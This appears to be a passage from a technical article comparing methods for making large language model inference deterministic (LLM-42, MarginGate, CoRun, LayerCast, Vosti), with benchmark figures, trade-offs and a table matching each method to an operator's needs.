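4. If the two passes agree, LLM-42 keeps all the tokens and gains one more from the verification pass. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, takes the verifier's token at that point, and discards the rest.
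5. It replaces the keys and values from the fast pass with those from the verification pass. Otherwise, small differences in the cache could change later tokens even after a successful check.

Every check adds at least one token to the reply, so the process cannot get stuck. With the same model, hardware and settings, the final tokens do not depend on the server's load. The user receives them in a burst after each check.

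LLM-42 depends on disagreements being rare. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the requests passed every check. Checking more tokens at once is more efficient per token, but an early disagreement then wastes more work. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46.4% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

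LLM-42's main advantage is that requests that don't need determinism keep the fast kernels. The 56% drop mentioned earlier comes from a test in which a server produced 845 tokens a second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request needed determinism, throughput fell to about 415 tokens a second in SGLang's deterministic mode, but only to 911 with LLM-42.

That measurement came from one small batch. In eight larger workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than that mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

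Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed determinism. In a separate test, LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B, and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, which changes the result much more than the rounding itself. The two papers used different models, baselines and loads, so neither result is general. An operator with a large mixture-of-experts model should measure how many tokens LLM-42 discards before adopting it.

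The prototype also pauses all requests during a check and doesn't support speculative decoding. It cannot reuse cached prefixes between requests or between turns of a conversation. For a coding agent that resends a long conversation with every step, recomputing the prefix may add more overhead than the checks.

### MarginGate: check only the close calls

Most of LLM-42's checks find nothing wrong. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that a larger batch changed the next token between 0.3% and 1.3% of the time in five models. The paper's method checks a token only if its lead over the second most likely one is below a chosen threshold.

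The table shows how much each method added to the running time of ordinary bf16 inference, on one A6000 GPU with batches of eight.

| Model | MarginGate | LLM-42 | LayerCast | Share of tokens MarginGate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 65% | 354% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 48% | 374% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 85% | 72% | 345% | 50% |

MarginGate saved a lot of time on the first two models but was slower than LLM-42 on the reasoning model, which had more near ties.

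MarginGate also doesn't guarantee that replies will match the deterministic ones. Chu and colleagues raised the threshold until every reply in their test matched. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest change they had measured in a logit was 0.91. Two logits moving in opposite directions could then close a gap of about 1.8, so a threshold of 2 should have been enough. But at that threshold only 98.3% of replies matched, and they had to use 4. The percentages in their results are consistent with about 120 replies per test. Even if 120 fresh replies all matched, that would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%, and the evidence here is weaker because the team chose the threshold using the same replies. MarginGate covers only greedy decoding, and it is better suited to evaluations where an occasional difference is acceptable than to audits where every reply must match.

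### CoRun: keep the batch the same size

CoRun keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt by itself, so other requests cannot affect that stage. It then runs every decoding step with the same number of slots, 256 in the paper's experiments, and fills empty ones with dummy tokens. Because the size never changes, position-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order.

CoRun turns off split-KV during decoding and uses a fixed order for all-reduce, because these two common operations are not position-invariant. It also ties random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, which makes seeded sampling repeatable.

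This should work because each decoding step starts from the same state in every run. The prompt always produces the same cache. If the cache and the preceding tokens are the same in two runs, the next decoding step produces the same logits, the request gets the same random number, and the server picks the same token, so the following step also starts from the same state. The argument holds only if all the other kernels are position-invariant.

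In their own test, the developers ran 32 prompts individually and then together on each of three large models, generating up to eight tokens per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. All tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly. Comparing log-probabilities is stricter than comparing only text, but eight tokens are weak evidence about long replies.

CoRun's throughput was between 15% and 324% higher than vLLM's in batch-invariant mode. For a batch of 32 requests, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds in ordinary vLLM, 32.6 in CoRun and 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode. The comparison used vLLM 0.25.0. vLLM has developed the mode further since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

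CoRun works best when many requests are waiting, as in a large evaluation. With a single active request, it became slower than the batch-invariant mode once it had to fill more than 64 places. Prompts also have to wait to be processed. In a test that began with 256 requests at once, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds on prompts and generated no further tokens in that time, which would be a serious drawback for a public chat service.

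CoRun's developers recommend it for reinforcement learning, where samplers handle many long replies at once. It would let engineers repeat the sampling exactly, but it controls only the sampler's batches. The trainer may therefore still compute different probabilities for the same tokens, as it may with LLM-42.

### LayerCast: make rounding errors smaller

LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, lets the order of additions change but reduces the effect on the results. It stores the weights of the model's linear layers in bf16, converts each layer's weights to fp32 just before using them, and does all calculations in fp32. This keeps intermediate results from being rounded to bf16, although the conversion adds no information to the weights. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than ordinary fp32 inference.

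The team tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two or four A100 GPUs with three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the model scored 43.3% with LayerCast in all six configurations, and between 36.7% and 53.3% with bf16. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of replies with LayerCast differed between configurations.

The 3.4% rate is low, but it could be higher for harder tasks. Two reasoning models tested in full fp32 still gave differing replies to 24% and 30% of hard programming problems.

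LayerCast is also the slowest method in the table above, taking about 4.5 times as long as bf16 on Llama 3.1 8B. But it reduces output differences caused by changes in GPU count as well as batch size, while ordinary batch-invariant modes offer no guarantee across GPU counts. This can help a researcher who wants comparable scores from different machines and whose test is small enough that the delay is acceptable.

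### Vosti: prove that the engine is deterministic

The scheduler and the cache can also change a result, so Qin and colleagues begin with a requirement for the whole engine. Two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state must produce identical logits and tokens at every position that both replies reach.

Vosti, an engine from September 2026, has a proof in two parts. The first part covers the scheduler and the cache, and shows that every stored key and value equals what the engine would get by computing the same text from the beginning. The engine can therefore share, delete or recompute cache entries without changing the result. When it looks for a cached prefix, it compares tokens instead of hashes, since two different texts could have the same hash.

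The second part covers the kernels. An automatic checker compares two uses of the same kernel, such as one request alone and the same request in a batch, and shows that both perform the same operations in the same order. The engine's 14,000 lines of code needed about 65,000 lines of proof, which a 64-core computer checks in under a minute.

On one H200, Vosti completed simulated agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' normal modes. Vosti runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so it cannot replace the engines behind the largest public services.

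### Repeatable answers can be wrong

All of these methods aim to make a server's outputs reproducible. Reproducible outputs can still differ from those the model should produce, as in the earlier example of an engine that sets every logit to zero.

The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 depended on batch size, so an invariance test could have found it if the test had included an affected batch size and configuration and compared the chosen tokens. A test that compares only logits, like the one by Qin and colleagues, would have passed because the logits were correct. CoRun's developers used a test that does compare tokens, but only between prompts run alone and in a batch of 32.

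Such a test would also find many harmless differences on an ordinary server, but with batch-invariant logits any changed token would have been suspicious.

The cheaper methods would have dealt with such a bug differently. LLM-42's verification pass always has the same size. If the bug didn't affect that size, the pass should have corrected the missing tokens, and the rising number of discarded tokens would have been a useful alarm. If the bug affected only that size, the pass would have replaced correct tokens with wrong ones. CoRun uses a single size for decoding, so the bug might have affected every batch or none. Vosti's proof assumes that the compiler is correct, so it would not have ruled out this bug, which was in a compiler.

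None of these tests would detect a precision error that is the same for every batch. In the earlier example, bf16 rounds a top-p threshold of 0.999 to 1, so the server includes some improbable tokens that it should exclude. To find this error, the operator has to compare the server with a reference implementation that handles the threshold correctly.

Determinism can also turn an intermittent fault into a permanent one for a particular prompt. In the earlier example of a precision mismatch, a different batch could change the rounding, so a second attempt might succeed. On a batch-invariant server with greedy decoding, the prompt would fail every time, so engineers could reproduce the fault immediately but users could not avoid it by retrying.

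### Matching the method to the need

An operator can make only some requests deterministic. Suppose a service needs 100 servers, and its deterministic mode loses 36% of throughput, the worst result in LLM-42's larger workloads. Running everything in that mode would take about 156 servers. If only 5% of requests need it, the operator can send them to a separate group of about 8 servers and keep 95 for the rest, 103 in total. A small group handles sudden bursts of requests less well, but this arrangement uses existing software and avoids the 56% slowdown in shared batches. LLM-42 is more attractive when deterministic requests are too few or too irregular to justify a separate group.

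| Need | Method to consider first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No determinism; save replies if a record is necessary | The operator needs a baseline to tell faults from normal variation |
| Finding a bug that depends on the batch | Replay the original batch, then compare with a batch-invariant mode | The mode may replace the faulty kernel |
| Testing a scheduler or cache change | Batch-invariant mode on test servers | Support varies by model and attention kernel |
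| Audits of a small share of requests | A separate group of batch-invariant servers, or LLM-42 | The operator must keep the old software and the same type of GPU |
| Large evaluations in which every request must be repeatable | CoRun or a batch-invariant mode | CoRun is inefficient when few requests are active |
| Evaluations that can tolerate rare differences | MarginGate, with greedy decoding | A threshold that worked in one test may fail in another |
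| Similar scores on different numbers of GPUs | LayerCast or fp32 | Both are slow, and some replies still differ |
| Exact agreement between a sampler and a trainer | Kernels that add in the same order in both engines | Older weights and changed token IDs can still cause a mismatch |
| Reinforcement learning that can tolerate some mismatch | Importance sampling, or fp16 in both engines | Neither removes the mismatch completely |
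| A proof of determinism for a supported model on one GPU | Vosti | The proof assumes a correct compiler |
| Correct answers | Comparison with a reference implementation, alongside any method above | The reference can contain the same error |
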